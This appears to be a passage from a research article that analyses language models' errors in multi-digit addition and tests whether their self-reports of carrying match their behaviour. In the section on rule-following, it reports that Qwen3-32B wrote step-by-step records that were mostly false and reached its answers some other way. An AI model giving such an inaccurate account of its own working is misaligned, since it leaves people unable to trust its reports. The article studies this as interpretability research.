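In 139+259, the tens digits add to 8, so lookahead correctly rules out a carry into the hundreds. The noisy estimate often gives 4 as the first digit, because the sum, 398, is so close to 400. In 141+251, the tens digits add to 9, so lookahead has to guess whether there is a carry. The estimate usually gives the correct first digit here, because the units digits are small enough to keep the sum, 392, further below 400.

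A more complicated version of column addition, in which most slips are close-carry errors, makes a different prediction. The tens column totals 10 in 147+255 and 9 in both 139+259 and 141+251, so errors would be likely in all three sums and unlikely only in 157+255. A model whose errors followed that pattern might still be carrying.

These predictions about the first digit apply to models that write one digit per token. For models with three-digit tokens, Baeumel and colleagues expect lookahead to appear at the boundary between tokens instead. In their example, 111,382+111,634=223,016, the hundreds digits add to 9 and receive a carry from the tens, so the digit at risk is the last one in the first token, the 3 in 223.

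### One column in ten

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add to 9, from 0+9 to 9+0. With random digits, lookahead therefore has to guess at one column in ten, and half the guesses are wrong. An answer digit that depends on a column of random digits is therefore right 95 percent of the time.

Baeumel and colleagues give a higher figure, 97.4 percent, for the first digit of a three-digit sum. They treat the 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely, and only a total of 9 requires a guess. But ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, while only one pair adds up to 0 and only one to 18. On random numbers, a model that got the first digit right 97 percent of the time would therefore be more accurate than the rule can be.

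For three-digit sums below 1,000, only the first digit can be wrong, so 95 percent of answers should be right. This assumes that the rule treats the units column as certain, since no carry can enter it. (Taken literally, the formula would require a guess there too, and could turn 32+47 into 89.) Adding two ten-digit numbers may require a guess in nine columns, so the chance of a fully correct answer is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63 percent. For twenty-digit numbers, it is about 38 percent.

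The rule is much less accurate on long carry chains. In 44445+55555=100000, four neighbouring columns have digits that add to 9, so using the rule means guessing four times and getting the whole answer right one time in sixteen. Plain column addition should be as accurate on this sum as on any other with five carries.

A fall in accuracy with length does not distinguish lookahead from adding in columns, though. Bie and colleagues consider a model that makes an error at each close carry with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. It gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1−p)ⁿ. They estimate that roughly 20 percent of columns have close carries, and counting digit pairs gives 19 percent, whether or not a carry comes in. If a model that added in columns made errors on about a quarter of its close carries, it would be wrong at about 5 percent of columns, the same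 rate as lookahead, and the two accuracy curves would be almost identical.

The position of the errors would still distinguish them. Lookahead fails only where the two digits themselves add to 9, which covers ten of the 19 cases. A model that slips at any close carry would also fail where the digits add to 10 and no carry comes in, or where they add to 8 and a carry brings the total to 9.

All these calculations assume that a model uses the same procedure throughout, but models may not, just as people often don't. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests a formula for how accuracy falls with length. The formula assumes that a model adds in the same way at every length. It fitted two of the three models tested but failed for Gemini Pro. The researchers then told the models to split each number into a list of digits and follow set steps, without calling the task addition, and the formula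 fitted all three.

They suggest that Gemini Pro, without the new instructions, may use different algorithms for different lengths. Those instructions also made the models write out every intermediate step, which could have made the errors more regular, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, errors pooled across lengths could match none of the four procedures even if the model used one of them at each length. A researcher should therefore compare the errors with each procedure separately at each length.

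## What models' wrong answers show

A researcher needs many errors to compare a model's mistakes with those that each method predicts. To collect them, Bie and colleagues at Google gave each model 10,000 random additions, 100 for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The two numbers in an addition always had the same length. Each prompt asked for the sum and ended "Write just the answer." They tried several other prompts, but none gave significantly better accuracy.

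The tests covered six models: Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. All six became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The decline was uneven, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, because it usually calculated the sum with a short program. Its remaining errors came when it didn't use a program or miscopied the result.

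GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, so they can still work through a sum in hidden text when told to write just the answer. Bie and colleagues don't state the reasoning settings, so an error could come from a mistake in that hidden working or from the forward passes that produced the answer itself.

Two types of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the answer matches the sum of the two numbers with one of them shifted sideways. Bie and colleagues tried shifts of up to ten places in either direction, and counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a shifted sum. For example, 555555+123456 is 679011. If the second number is shifted one place to the right, the sum becomes 5555550+123456=5679006, so an answer that starts with 567900 counts as misaligned. A random answer would match one of the shifted sums about 0.002 percent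 of the time.

An error counted as a close-carry error if the first wrong digit from the left was one too high and the column to its right totalled 9, or if it was one too low and that column totalled 10. If the first wrong digit were random, about 2 percent of errors would meet this rule.

Together the two types explained 92.4 percent of errors for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9 percent for GPT-5. The lowest figure for any model was 55.6 percent, for Gemma 3 27B. Most of Claude's errors were close-carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Only 3 percent of the errors that fitted either type fitted both. Some models also often wrote answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

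### Shifted numbers and tokens

The three Google models typically shifted a number by one place, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted it by three. These shifts match the number of digits in a full token for each model. GPT-4o uses tokens of up to three digits, and Claude Opus 4.1 probably does too, because Anthropic's token counter goes up by one for every three digits. The Google models appear to use one token per digit.

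GPT-5 also reads digits in groups of three, and its accuracy followed a cycle of three. It did better on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, which leave no shorter group at the end. Misalignment errors followed the same cycle in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the Google models. But models that read one digit at a time made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help models align digits, and that mixing tokens of different lengths undoes some of the benefit.

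*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) had already found that digit grouping affected addition in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models grouped digits from the left, so they read 8302080+3529456 as 830 208 0 plus 352 945 6 and had to write the answer as 118 315 36. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, made the groups start from the right. On 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, the commas raised accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 percent for GPT-4. Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well. Extra spaces that left the grouping unchanged did not help, so the improvement came from the grouping and not from the additional tokens.

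Singh and Strouse then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of sums. When the numbers were written without commas and the answer had more digits than either number being added, it got only 8.25 percent right. In nearly all of its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. A pupil adding in columns would have no reason to fail at the fourth digit from the left.

That pattern did not appear when the answer was the same length as one of the numbers, or when commas fixed the grouping of digits. Under those conditions GPT-3.5 made 81 errors. In 77 of them a digit was off by one, and in 75 of those 77 it was the last digit of a token, which receives the carry from the next token. Such a model seems prone to mistakes when carrying from one three-digit group to the next, whereas models usually describe carrying from the units to the tens. These errors are therefore weak evidence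 about how a model adds 36+59, where each number fits inside a single token.

The length of the answer can't by itself explain GPT-5's cycle of three. The sum of two random numbers of equal length has one more digit than they do about 60 percent of the time, whatever their length, so the difficulty this causes should lower accuracy at every length.

Some misalignment errors may also be correct additions of the wrong numbers. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that models solving word problems sometimes miscopied a number, for instance writing 1,337,042 as 13,337,042. In a sample of 100 answers by Qwen 2.5 7B to problems with numbers in the millions, four contained such a copying error. If a model repeats a digit partway through the first of two long numbers and then adds correctly, its answer will start exactly as if the second number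 had been shifted one place to the right. Repeating a whole three-digit token would look like a shift of three places. In such cases the model could have added in columns, as it reported.

Misalignment errors count against one rival method, in which the model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. A model that relied on a rough estimate should get the first digit right, but in the example above the misaligned answer starts with 5 and the correct one starts with 6.

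### Errors at 9 and 10

If a model has the same independent chance p of an error at each of n close carries, its accuracy under Bie and colleagues' formula is (1−p)ⁿ. When p is 0.02, accuracy is about 74 percent with 15 close carries and about 55 percent with 30.

To test this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and left out wrong answers of other types. They set p to match each model's error rate and counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If errors are independent, the chance of getting exactly i right before the first mistake is p(1−p)ⁱ. With p at 0.02, 2 percent of answers would have their first mistake at the first close carry and 1.5 percent at the fifteenth.

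The counts were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. The fit was worse for several other models, which were less likely to go wrong at the last close carry, the one nearest the units. Lookahead would produce some of this effect, because it needs no guess in the units column. The researchers set p from the error rate at 15 close carries, so they tested where errors fall within a sum, but not whether accuracy drops as predicted when n grows.

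### What the errors say about a report of carrying

Bie and colleagues sorted each model's errors by the size of the mistake and the total of the next column. By far the most common combinations were a missing carry when the next column totalled 10 and an extra carry when it totalled 9. If a model added in columns and sometimes dropped carries at random, it should drop the carry from a column that totals 17 as often as from one that totals 10. Only about 19 percent of carries in random sums come from columns that total exactly 10, so about four in five dropped carries should come from higher totals. Dropping carries also can't explain why a model would carry at 9.

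This is strong evidence against simple forgetting. It also differs from what Klein and colleagues found in people, who took steadily longer as the sum of the units digits rose. Their result suggests that people find a units sum of 17 harder than one of 10.

Other results support the same conclusion. Singh and Strouse found no trend in GPT-3.5's accuracy with the number of carries in a sum, although each carry should be another chance to forget one. Dalton found that Olmo-3-7B's accuracy generally fell as numbers got longer. Among sums with the same number of digits, however, accuracy did not fall steadily as the longest carry chain grew. Dalton's figures combine direct answers with answers that followed written working, so they are weaker evidence about either kind of answer.

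These errors could also be slips in the school method, which is how Bie and colleagues introduce them. A pupil can write a number in the wrong columns, and a pupil who is unsure whether a column has reached ten will make most mistakes when it adds up to 9 or 10. A network's carrying step could be unreliable near ten and reliable elsewhere for a similar reason. If so, the model's report would be roughly right, but the model would be weak at judging when to carry. The clustering of errors doesn't rule this out.

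The classification can't settle the matter either, because it doesn't take into account any digits after the first wrong one. For 152+251=403, the answers 303 and 393 both count as close-carry errors. A model that answers 303 has written the correct tens digit and lost only the carry, while one that answers 393 may have calculated 5+5 as 9.

Dividing close-carry errors more finely would help distinguish one-digit lookahead from the noisy estimate of size that Wen and colleagues propose. This test is an inference from how the methods work, and Bie and colleagues did not measure it. A column can total 10 because its digits add to 9 and a carry comes in, or because they add to 10 and no carry comes in. One-digit lookahead is unreliable only when the digits add to 9. The noisy estimate should be unreliable for both kinds of column, because both leave the sum only just large enough to need a carry.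 Totals of 9 divide in the same way, into 9 with no carry and 8 with one.

The table gives the predicted chance of a wrong first digit for four sums. The figures for blurred size again use a noise level of 0.05.

| Sum | Tens digits add to | Carry from units | Tens total | One-digit lookahead | Blurred size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147+256=403 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 50% | 27% |
| 152+251=403 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 27% |
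| 146+251=397 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 50% | 27% |
| 148+249=397 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0% | 27% |

Comparing sums with the same answer, as the table does, matters because in random sums a blurred sense of size would also cause more errors where the digits add to 9. Those sums tend to be closer to the point where a carry is needed. At the same noise level, the error rate would be about 28 percent where the digits add to 9 and about 12 percent at other close carries. A researcher who saw only that errors were more common at 9 might wrongly conclude that the model was using lookahead. A model that makes as many errors on 152+251 as on 147+256, which both equal 403, is probably not using lookahead. If it makes errors only on 147+256, a blurred sense of size is the less likely explanation.

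A faulty carrying step in the school method could make all four sums about equally hard, and so could a blurred estimate of size. To separate the two explanations, a researcher can change the ones digits. In both 152+251=403 and 155+253=408, the tens digits add to 10 and the ones digits produce no carry. If the model uses only the column total to decide whether to carry, it should fail equally often on both sums. If it relies on a blurred estimate of size, its error rate should fall from 27 percent on the first sum to about 5 percent on the second, because 408 is further above 400.

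In Wen and colleagues' data, errors peaked where the lower digits were close to producing an extra carry and were rare in between, as expected if the model represents size only approximately. But a carrying step that often failed at 9 and 10 would produce a similar peak. The sums also had three numbers instead of two. Wen and colleagues also present evidence from inside the network, which belongs with the other internal evidence.

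### Models of late 2026

Most of the models in Bie and colleagues' study date from 2025, and newer models are much more accurate. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave several models 20 sums at each of five lengths, which appears to be the closest test of late-2026 models.

| Model | 10, 30 and 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
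| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 of 60 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Twenty random 100-digit sums contain about 380 close carries. A model with a 2 percent chance of error at each would get them all right less than once in a thousand attempts, so the three best models must be more reliable than that. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors occurred because it ran out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol's and Claude Opus 5.5's wrong answers were all complete, and differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits. A single wrong digit could be a close-carry error, and hundreds could mean that the model dropped or repeated a digit and shifted everything after it. These explanations are guesses, because Mohsenvand did not classify the errors.

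Mohsenvand also ran these models with a high level of reasoning, so the results are about addition with written working, while the self-report about 36+59 was about a direct answer. To get more errors in direct answers, a researcher can turn reasoning off where the provider allows it, or use a small open model. Without written working, Qwen3.5-0.8B got none of Mohsenvand's 20 ten-digit sums right.

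Small models also make enough multiplication errors to study. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five of them 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four to answer directly. Accuracy ranged from 25 to 61 percent. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, its errors did not cluster near carry boundaries, whereas errors in addition do.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 92.7 percent of the time, against about 44 percent by chance. Missing a single carry would change the digit from odd to even or from even to odd, so most of these errors can't be single missed carries. The Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern. A pattern found in one operation or model therefore may not appear in another.

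Repeating the same questions can also reveal errors in models that usually succeed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models elementary tasks in four closely related versions and ran each version six times. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of single attempts correctly, but their estimated chance of getting 16 out of 16 attempts at a task right, with four attempts per version, averaged only 85.8 percent. Arithmetic made up just 3 of the 136 groups of tasks, and the researchers kept only prompts that some earlier model had failed, so these figures are a poor guide to how often models fail at addition. The same design would work for addition, though, with sums like 147+256 and 152+251 as the related versions.

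A researcher can also choose harder sums. Wen and colleagues found that the fitted noise in Qwen3-4B rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.25 with five, so adding more numbers should produce more errors. For sums of two numbers, the researcher can choose numbers that produce more close carries. If a model makes one error per thousand close carries, collecting 100 errors takes about 5,300 random sums of 100 digits, but only 2,000 if half the columns are close carries. If a provider reveals the probabilities a model gives to possible tokens, correct answers are useful too. A model that answers 403 may still give some probability to starting with a 3, and the researcher can check whether that probability rises where lookahead predicts errors.

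## Experiments that vary digit length, carries and instructions

In random sums, length, carries and token boundaries all vary at once, so it is hard to tell which caused an error. Several experiments instead change one feature of the problem or the prompt. Baeumel and colleagues varied the carries, writing 100 three-digit additions for each of five carry conditions. They presented each addition as a bare prompt, such as "147 + 255 =", so the models answered directly. The table gives first-digit accuracy, in percent, for the two models that write one digit per token.

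| Tens digits add to | Carry from units | Example | One-digit lookahead | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | No | 231+124=355 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 or less | Yes | 236+125=361 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 9 | No | 256+142=398 | 50 | 71 | 86 |
| 9 | Yes | 246+155=401 | 50 | 77 | 81 |
| 10 or more | Not specified | 252+163=415 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Both models failed almost only on sums whose tens digits add to 9. The results in the third row are the hardest to explain by forgotten carries, because 256+142 involves no carry. Llama-3-8B, which writes a three-digit answer as one token, got at least 99 percent right in every condition.

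These results also help test two other explanations, close-carry errors and a noisy estimate of size. Among pairs of digits that add to 8 or less, one in five adds to exactly 8. If the digits were otherwise random, about 20 sums in the second row had a tens column of 8 plus a carry, which makes 9, and up to 20 sums in the last row had a column total of exactly 10 with no carry coming in. If Mistral made errors at every close carry as often as it did where the digits add to 9, it should have made about ten on these sums. A noisy estimate, at the noise level used earlier, would produce up to five. Mistral made none and Gemma made two. This favours lookahead over both explanations, though more clearly over close-carry errors than over the noisy estimate.

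Where the lookahead rule has to guess, though, it should be right half the time, and the models were right 71 to 86 percent of the time. Baeumel and colleagues' main numerical evidence for the rule is that it predicts 97.4 percent accuracy on the first digit of random sums, while Gemma scored 97.1 percent and Mistral 94.6 (98.0 and 97.5 with a worked example in the prompt). But the rule actually gives 95 percent on random digits, as calculated earlier, so the close match is partly luck.

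For Llama-3-8B, the researchers used six-digit numbers, so that the answer took two tokens. Accuracy fell sharply on the last digit of the first token when a carry had to travel to it from two columns away, as lookahead predicts. They did not ask any of the models how it had added the numbers.

### More numbers, and the digits a model finds easy

Adding more than two numbers makes lookahead less reliable. With four numbers, a carry can be as large as 3, so a tens column whose digits add to 28 may produce a carry of 2 or 3. When adding k numbers (up to ten), the rule leaves the carry ambiguous for k−1 of the ten possible last digits of a column's sum. Guesses in those cases are wrong half the time, so with random digits the rule's accuracy on the next digit is 1−(k−1)/20. The table compares this accuracy, in percent, with Baeumel and colleagues' results for three-digit numbers with no worked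 example in the prompt.

| Numbers added | Lookahead, hundreds digit | Mistral, hundreds digit | Gemma, hundreds digit | Mistral, units digit | Gemma, units digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 95 | 97 | 95 | 98 |
| 3 | 90 | 88 | 85 | 79 | 75 |
| 4 | 85 | 79 | 83 | 64 | 58 |
| 6 | 75 | 64 | 66 | 33 | 21 |

On the hundreds digit, the models stay fairly close to the rule when adding up to four numbers. The decline is weak evidence for lookahead, because a model that added in columns would also have more digits to add and larger carries to track.

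Column addition and lookahead both predict that the units digit will be the easiest, because no carry enters its column. Yet with six numbers, both models got the hundreds digit right about two or three times as often as the units digit. A rough sense of the sum's size can help with the hundreds digit but not with the units. So the models are using neither column addition with a few lost carries nor lookahead alone to add six numbers.

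Newer models also have trouble adding a third number. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o got 92 percent of ten-digit sums right with two numbers and 50 percent with three. With five-digit numbers, it got 99 percent right whether it added two or three.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) had already found the same better performance on leading digits in multiplication. Models often predicted the first digit of a long product correctly and confidently but failed on the last. For 34567×12348=426833316, the last digit requires only 7×8=56, while the first depends in principle on every digit of both numbers. A pupil multiplying on paper finds the 6 first and the leading 4 last, but a rough estimate, 3.5×1.2, is enough to get the 4.

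Gambardella and colleagues then supplied all the correct digits before the last one. On products of two five-digit numbers, this raised Llama 2-13B's average confidence in the correct last digit from 0.13 to 0.43, and Mistral-7B's from 0.22 to 0.55. Someone multiplying 7 by 8 to find the last digit would not need the earlier digits. They may help the model because they indicate that the units digit comes next, or because the model has learned to produce last digits only after the others. Either way, the school method produces digits in the reverse of the order that is easiest for a model. This evidence comes from the model's confidence in each digit, not from a self-report.

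### Swapped numbers, new symbols and supplied rules

Column addition should be equally reliable for 59+36 and 36+59, and it shouldn't matter what the digits look like. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested both expectations on 12 models, using numbers of up to 20 digits.

Some models consistently added two numbers correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other. Llama-3.3-70B did this in all ten attempts on 1,771 of 50,000 pairs, while Qwen2.5-72B did it on 25. Random errors would rarely repeat ten times, so Llama's failures need another explanation. They count against plain column addition, and also against lookahead and the noisy estimate, which depend only on the column sums. A model that recalls answers might have memorized a sum in only one order. Alternatively, a model may read the second number less reliably than the first and then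 add correctly.

Replacing the digits with letters had a much larger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8 to 7.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V3's from 98.9 to 16.1 percent. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match token patterns and have not learned the rule. But the new task requires the model to translate every digit as well as add. People who carry correctly would also struggle with ten new digits, because they have memorized sums like 6+9 in familiar numerals.

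Results from a reasoning model support this objection. Yan and colleagues had another model, Phi-4, grade whether solutions added the digits in each position correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 20 percent with ordinary digits to 0.1 percent with symbols. The score of a version trained to reason fell only from 46 to 40 percent, perhaps because it could write the translation down before adding. *Semantic Deception* (2025) describes a better-controlled design for studying the translation step, in which the same five additions are repeated and only the dictionary of symbols changes.

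Yan and colleagues also varied the instructions. In three conditions they gave the model the rules of addition with examples, and in another, "Explain-and-Do", they asked it to explain its approach before answering. The table shows the percentage of solutions in which Phi-4 graded the carrying as correct.

| Model | No instructions | Rules supplied (three versions) | Explain first |
|---|---|---|---|
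| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 | 38, 55, 42 | 72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 63 | 28, 57, 32 | 71 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 47 | 3, 6, 5 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 9, 15, 12 | 25 |

A reminder to carry should do little harm to a model that already adds by carrying, so the drop in scores when the prompt included the rules is some evidence against the usual self-report. The evidence isn't strong, because the rules also made the prompt longer and more complicated, and the researchers did not test an equally long prompt about something else. The pattern also didn't hold for every model. One version of the rules slightly improved Llama-3.2-11B's score, and explaining first hurt Qwen1.5-7B's score almost as much as the rules did.

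The explanations are a kind of self-report, but Yan and colleagues used them only to see whether performance changed. They did not check whether a model that described carrying made the errors expected of a model that carries. Because each explanation came before the answer, it also served as written working and may have changed how the model added.

### A curve for accuracy and length

If a model uses one procedure for sums of every length, its accuracy should change smoothly as the numbers get longer. Yan and colleagues report that many models instead got worse at 4 to 6 digits and improved again at 8 to 10, which they attribute to the models using different tricks for different lengths. They report a less dramatic pattern for Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell from 99 percent at three digits to 79 percent at nine, stayed there up to 13, and then fell again.

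In *A model of errors in transformers*, Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli propose a formula for a regular decline in accuracy, which can help researchers recognise an irregular one. At each step of an addition, a model needs only two digits and a carry, and should ignore the rest of the text. They suppose that it never ignores the rest completely. In their account, the stray influences add up as the numbers get longer, and the model writes a wrong token once their combined effect passes a threshold.

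The simplest version of this idea would give each digit its own small chance of error, independent of the others. Raju and Netrapalli found that the resulting formula did not fit their data well. They argue that errors within a sum are related, because the same slightly wrong settings affect every step. They therefore model only the largest disturbance that occurs while the model writes an answer, and the sum is right if this stays below the threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers:

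- r, the noise rate, is the average squared size of this disturbance, relative to the squared threshold, for a sum one digit long. For numbers of c digits, it grows to rc².
- q is roughly the number of independent directions in which the disturbance can push the answer, or, loosely, how many wrong tokens compete with the right one.

If the disturbance in each direction follows a bell curve, the accuracy a is

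a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, and γ is the incomplete gamma function, which adds up only part of the same integral. The formula gives the probability that q squared random numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve, add up to less than q/(rc²). When q is 2, it simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

When q is 2 and r is 0.004, close to the values for plain addition by DeepSeek R1, accuracy is almost 100 percent at 5 digits, 92 percent at 10, 46 percent at 20 and 14 percent at 40. If errors were independent and accuracy at 10 digits were still 92 percent, accuracy would be 84 percent at 20 digits and 71 percent at 40. So the new curve stays flat for longer and then drops much more steeply.

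Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually with 200 problems at each length. All three models had reasoning turned on, so they did not answer directly. The formula fit the accuracy data well for almost every combination of model and task. It failed completely only on plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose and fell too erratically to fit any choice of r and q.

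Because of this failure, Raju and Netrapalli ran the test described earlier, in which they imposed a set of steps to see whether Gemini Pro had been switching methods with length. For 36 and 59, the steps are:

1. Split the numbers into lists of digits: [3, 6] and [5, 9].
2. Reverse the lists: [6, 3] and [9, 5].
3. Pair the entries: (6, 9) and (3, 5).
4. Add each pair: [15, 8].
5. Keep the units of each entry and carry the tens to the next: [5, 9].
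6. Reverse the list: [9, 5].
7. Join the digits: 95.

This is column addition, and Gemini Pro's accuracy with it followed the curve. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2b, did not learn one general algorithm for adding numbers of up to nine digits, which makes switching more plausible.

But Gemini Pro might instead use one method throughout and check its work more carefully at some lengths than at others. The imposed steps would also remove that variation. A good fit is also less informative than a poor one, because many procedures that gradually become less reliable would produce a curve of this shape. The formula fits the data about equally well with rc in place of rc². Gemini Pro's fitted q for the imposed procedure was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

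A good fit to the curve can't identify a procedure, because the two models that fitted it in both conditions performed very differently in each. According to their fitted curves, Gemini Flash would get about 49 percent of 20-digit sums right when adding freely and 79 percent with the imposed steps. For DeepSeek R1, the figures are about 45 and 95 percent. When adding freely, these two models may use another method, or they may add in columns but make more errors.

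Binary addition uses the same carrying procedure as decimal addition, but with only the digits 0 and 1. A close carry in binary is a column total of 1 or 2, which occurs in three columns out of four, compared with about one in five in decimal. If every close carry were equally likely to cause an error, a binary sum would be as hard as a decimal sum about four times as long. But in the fitted curves, the typical disturbance reaches the threshold at 11 digits in binary and 16 in decimal for Gemini Flash, and at 15 and 16 for DeepSeek R1. Close carries are therefore probably not the main source of these models' errors when they can write out their working, unless the models convert binary numbers to decimal first.

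Raju and Netrapalli's experiment resembles the no-choice condition in psychology, but the researchers supplied the strategy themselves and did not ask the models how they had added.

### When a model does not follow the rule

Raju and Netrapalli asked the models for every intermediate result but judged accuracy by the final sum alone, which doesn't show whether the models followed the steps. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) checked the steps too, as part of a wider argument about whether a finite set of answers can show that a model follows a rule.

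They gave models the same additions, 100 at each length, with three prompts. One asked only for the sum, another asked for a plan and a step-by-step calculation, and the third supplied a recursive rule. The rule was to add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, write down one digit of the answer, remove the last digits, and repeat until no digits were left. The model had to record both numbers, the carry and the answer so far at every step. The researchers turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, so the only working was what the prompt asked for.

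The rule seemed to help Qwen3-32B with long numbers. At 35 digits, the model got 39 percent of sums right with the rule, 26 percent when answering directly and 14 percent with its own step-by-step working. The other models almost always did worse with the rule than with the better of the other two prompts.

The recorded steps show that Qwen3-32B rarely followed the rule. It removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9 percent of the time, but its new carry was right in only 49 percent of steps, about what it would have scored by always writing the same digit. At five digits, 90 of its 100 sums were right, but only 24 had every recorded step correct. Across all lengths, it gave 594 correct sums, and only 28 matched the result of its last recorded step.

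In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add 55900 and 40560. It wrote a 0 as the next digit of the answer at every step, and its final record gives 100000. It then answered 96460, which is correct, so it must have obtained the sum in some way other than reading it off its record. Someone who saw only that the rule improved accuracy might have thought the model was following it.

The step records are the closest thing to a self-report in this study, because Barman and colleagues did not ask the models how they had reached their direct answers. Qwen3-32B's records were mostly false, even though it wrote them before answering.

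### Imposing the procedure that the model reports

None of these five studies took the method a model reported, told the model to use it, and compared the resulting errors with those it made when free to add as it liked. Such a test, adapted from the choice/no-choice method, could work as follows:

1. Collect free performance. Give each sum in a new conversation, ask for only the answer, and say nothing about method.

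2. Collect the reports. Once the answer is fixed, ask how the model reached it, including which column it started with and how it dealt with any carry. Turn the usual report into exact instructions.

3. Impose the reported procedure. In new conversations, give the same sums with these instructions. In one version the model works silently and writes only the answer, and in another it writes every step.

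4. Impose a rival in the same two ways, such as estimating the total and then fixing the last digit. Include a control prompt of similar length that doesn't mention a method.

5. Compare the errors separately for each type of sum and each length.

The experiment should use sums on which the procedures differ, such as the four types with answers near 400 compared earlier (147+256, 152+251 and so on). With 400 sums of each type, the margin of error on an error rate of 25 percent is about four percentage points. If a model makes no errors on three-digit numbers, the experiment should use longer sums with the same patterns.

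The silent version is closest to free performance because the model's output has the same form in both, but nobody can see whether the model followed the instruction. Comparing rival instructions gives a partial check. If the model makes the same errors whether it is told to carry or to estimate, the instructions probably had no effect, and a match between free and imposed performance would not be evidence about the model's method.

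In the written version, the researcher can check each step and discard sums on which the model did not follow the procedure, as Qwen3-32B usually did not. But writing out the steps may make the model more accurate, so lower accuracy when it answers directly doesn't show that the report is false. It is better to compare which types of sum are hardest in each condition. Suppose a model reports column addition and, when it writes out the columns, makes its few errors equally often on 147+256 and 152+251. If its direct answers are wrong on a quarter of sums like the first and on almost none like the second, the reported procedure is a poor explanation of those answers. If both conditions show the same order of difficulty and the rival procedure would produce a different one, the result gives the report some support.

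A match would be most convincing if the procedure had an unusual weakness. If the model does written column addition almost perfectly, there are too few errors to compare. The researcher can use a smaller model or compare effort instead.

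## Time and computing effort as substitutes for response time

When a model makes too few errors to compare, a researcher needs a measure that varies among correct answers. Psychologists use response time, which is informative if extra steps take extra time. For a language model, possible substitutes are the clock time it takes, the probabilities it gives to tokens, the network layer at which an answer settles, and the length of its written working.

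### Clock time

A standard transformer puts every token through the same layers in the same order, so the amount of computing depends on how many tokens the text contains and hardly at all on which tokens they are. Some large models use only a few of their parts for each token, but usually the same number each time. The questions 231+124 and 246+155 have the same number of tokens, and so do their answers, 355 and 401. A model that answers them directly does about the same amount of computing for both, although 246+155 has two carries and 231+124 has none.

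The network runs the same layers whether or not a sum involves a carry, so any carrying has to happen within them. If a person took equally long over a sum with a carry and one without, we would doubt that carrying was a separate step for them. Equal times from a model are not evidence of whether it carries as a separate step, because column addition, lookahead, estimation and recall all predict them.

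Unequal times can also mislead. A model whose tokens hold up to three digits writes the answer to 600+399 as one token, 999, but needs two for the answer to 600+400, because 1000 has four digits. The second token requires another forward pass, and a researcher who measures only the total time might attribute the extra time to carrying.

*Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, a study of multiple-choice questions in oral and maxillofacial surgery, compared six systems' response times on right and wrong answers. GPT-4o took a median of 0.2 seconds for both. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. We would expect this if time mostly reflects the number of tokens and o3 writes more on questions it finds hard. This explanation fits Gemini Flash less well. It was the fastest system, with a median of 0.1 seconds, but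 was also significantly quicker when it was right. Differences in question length might explain this.

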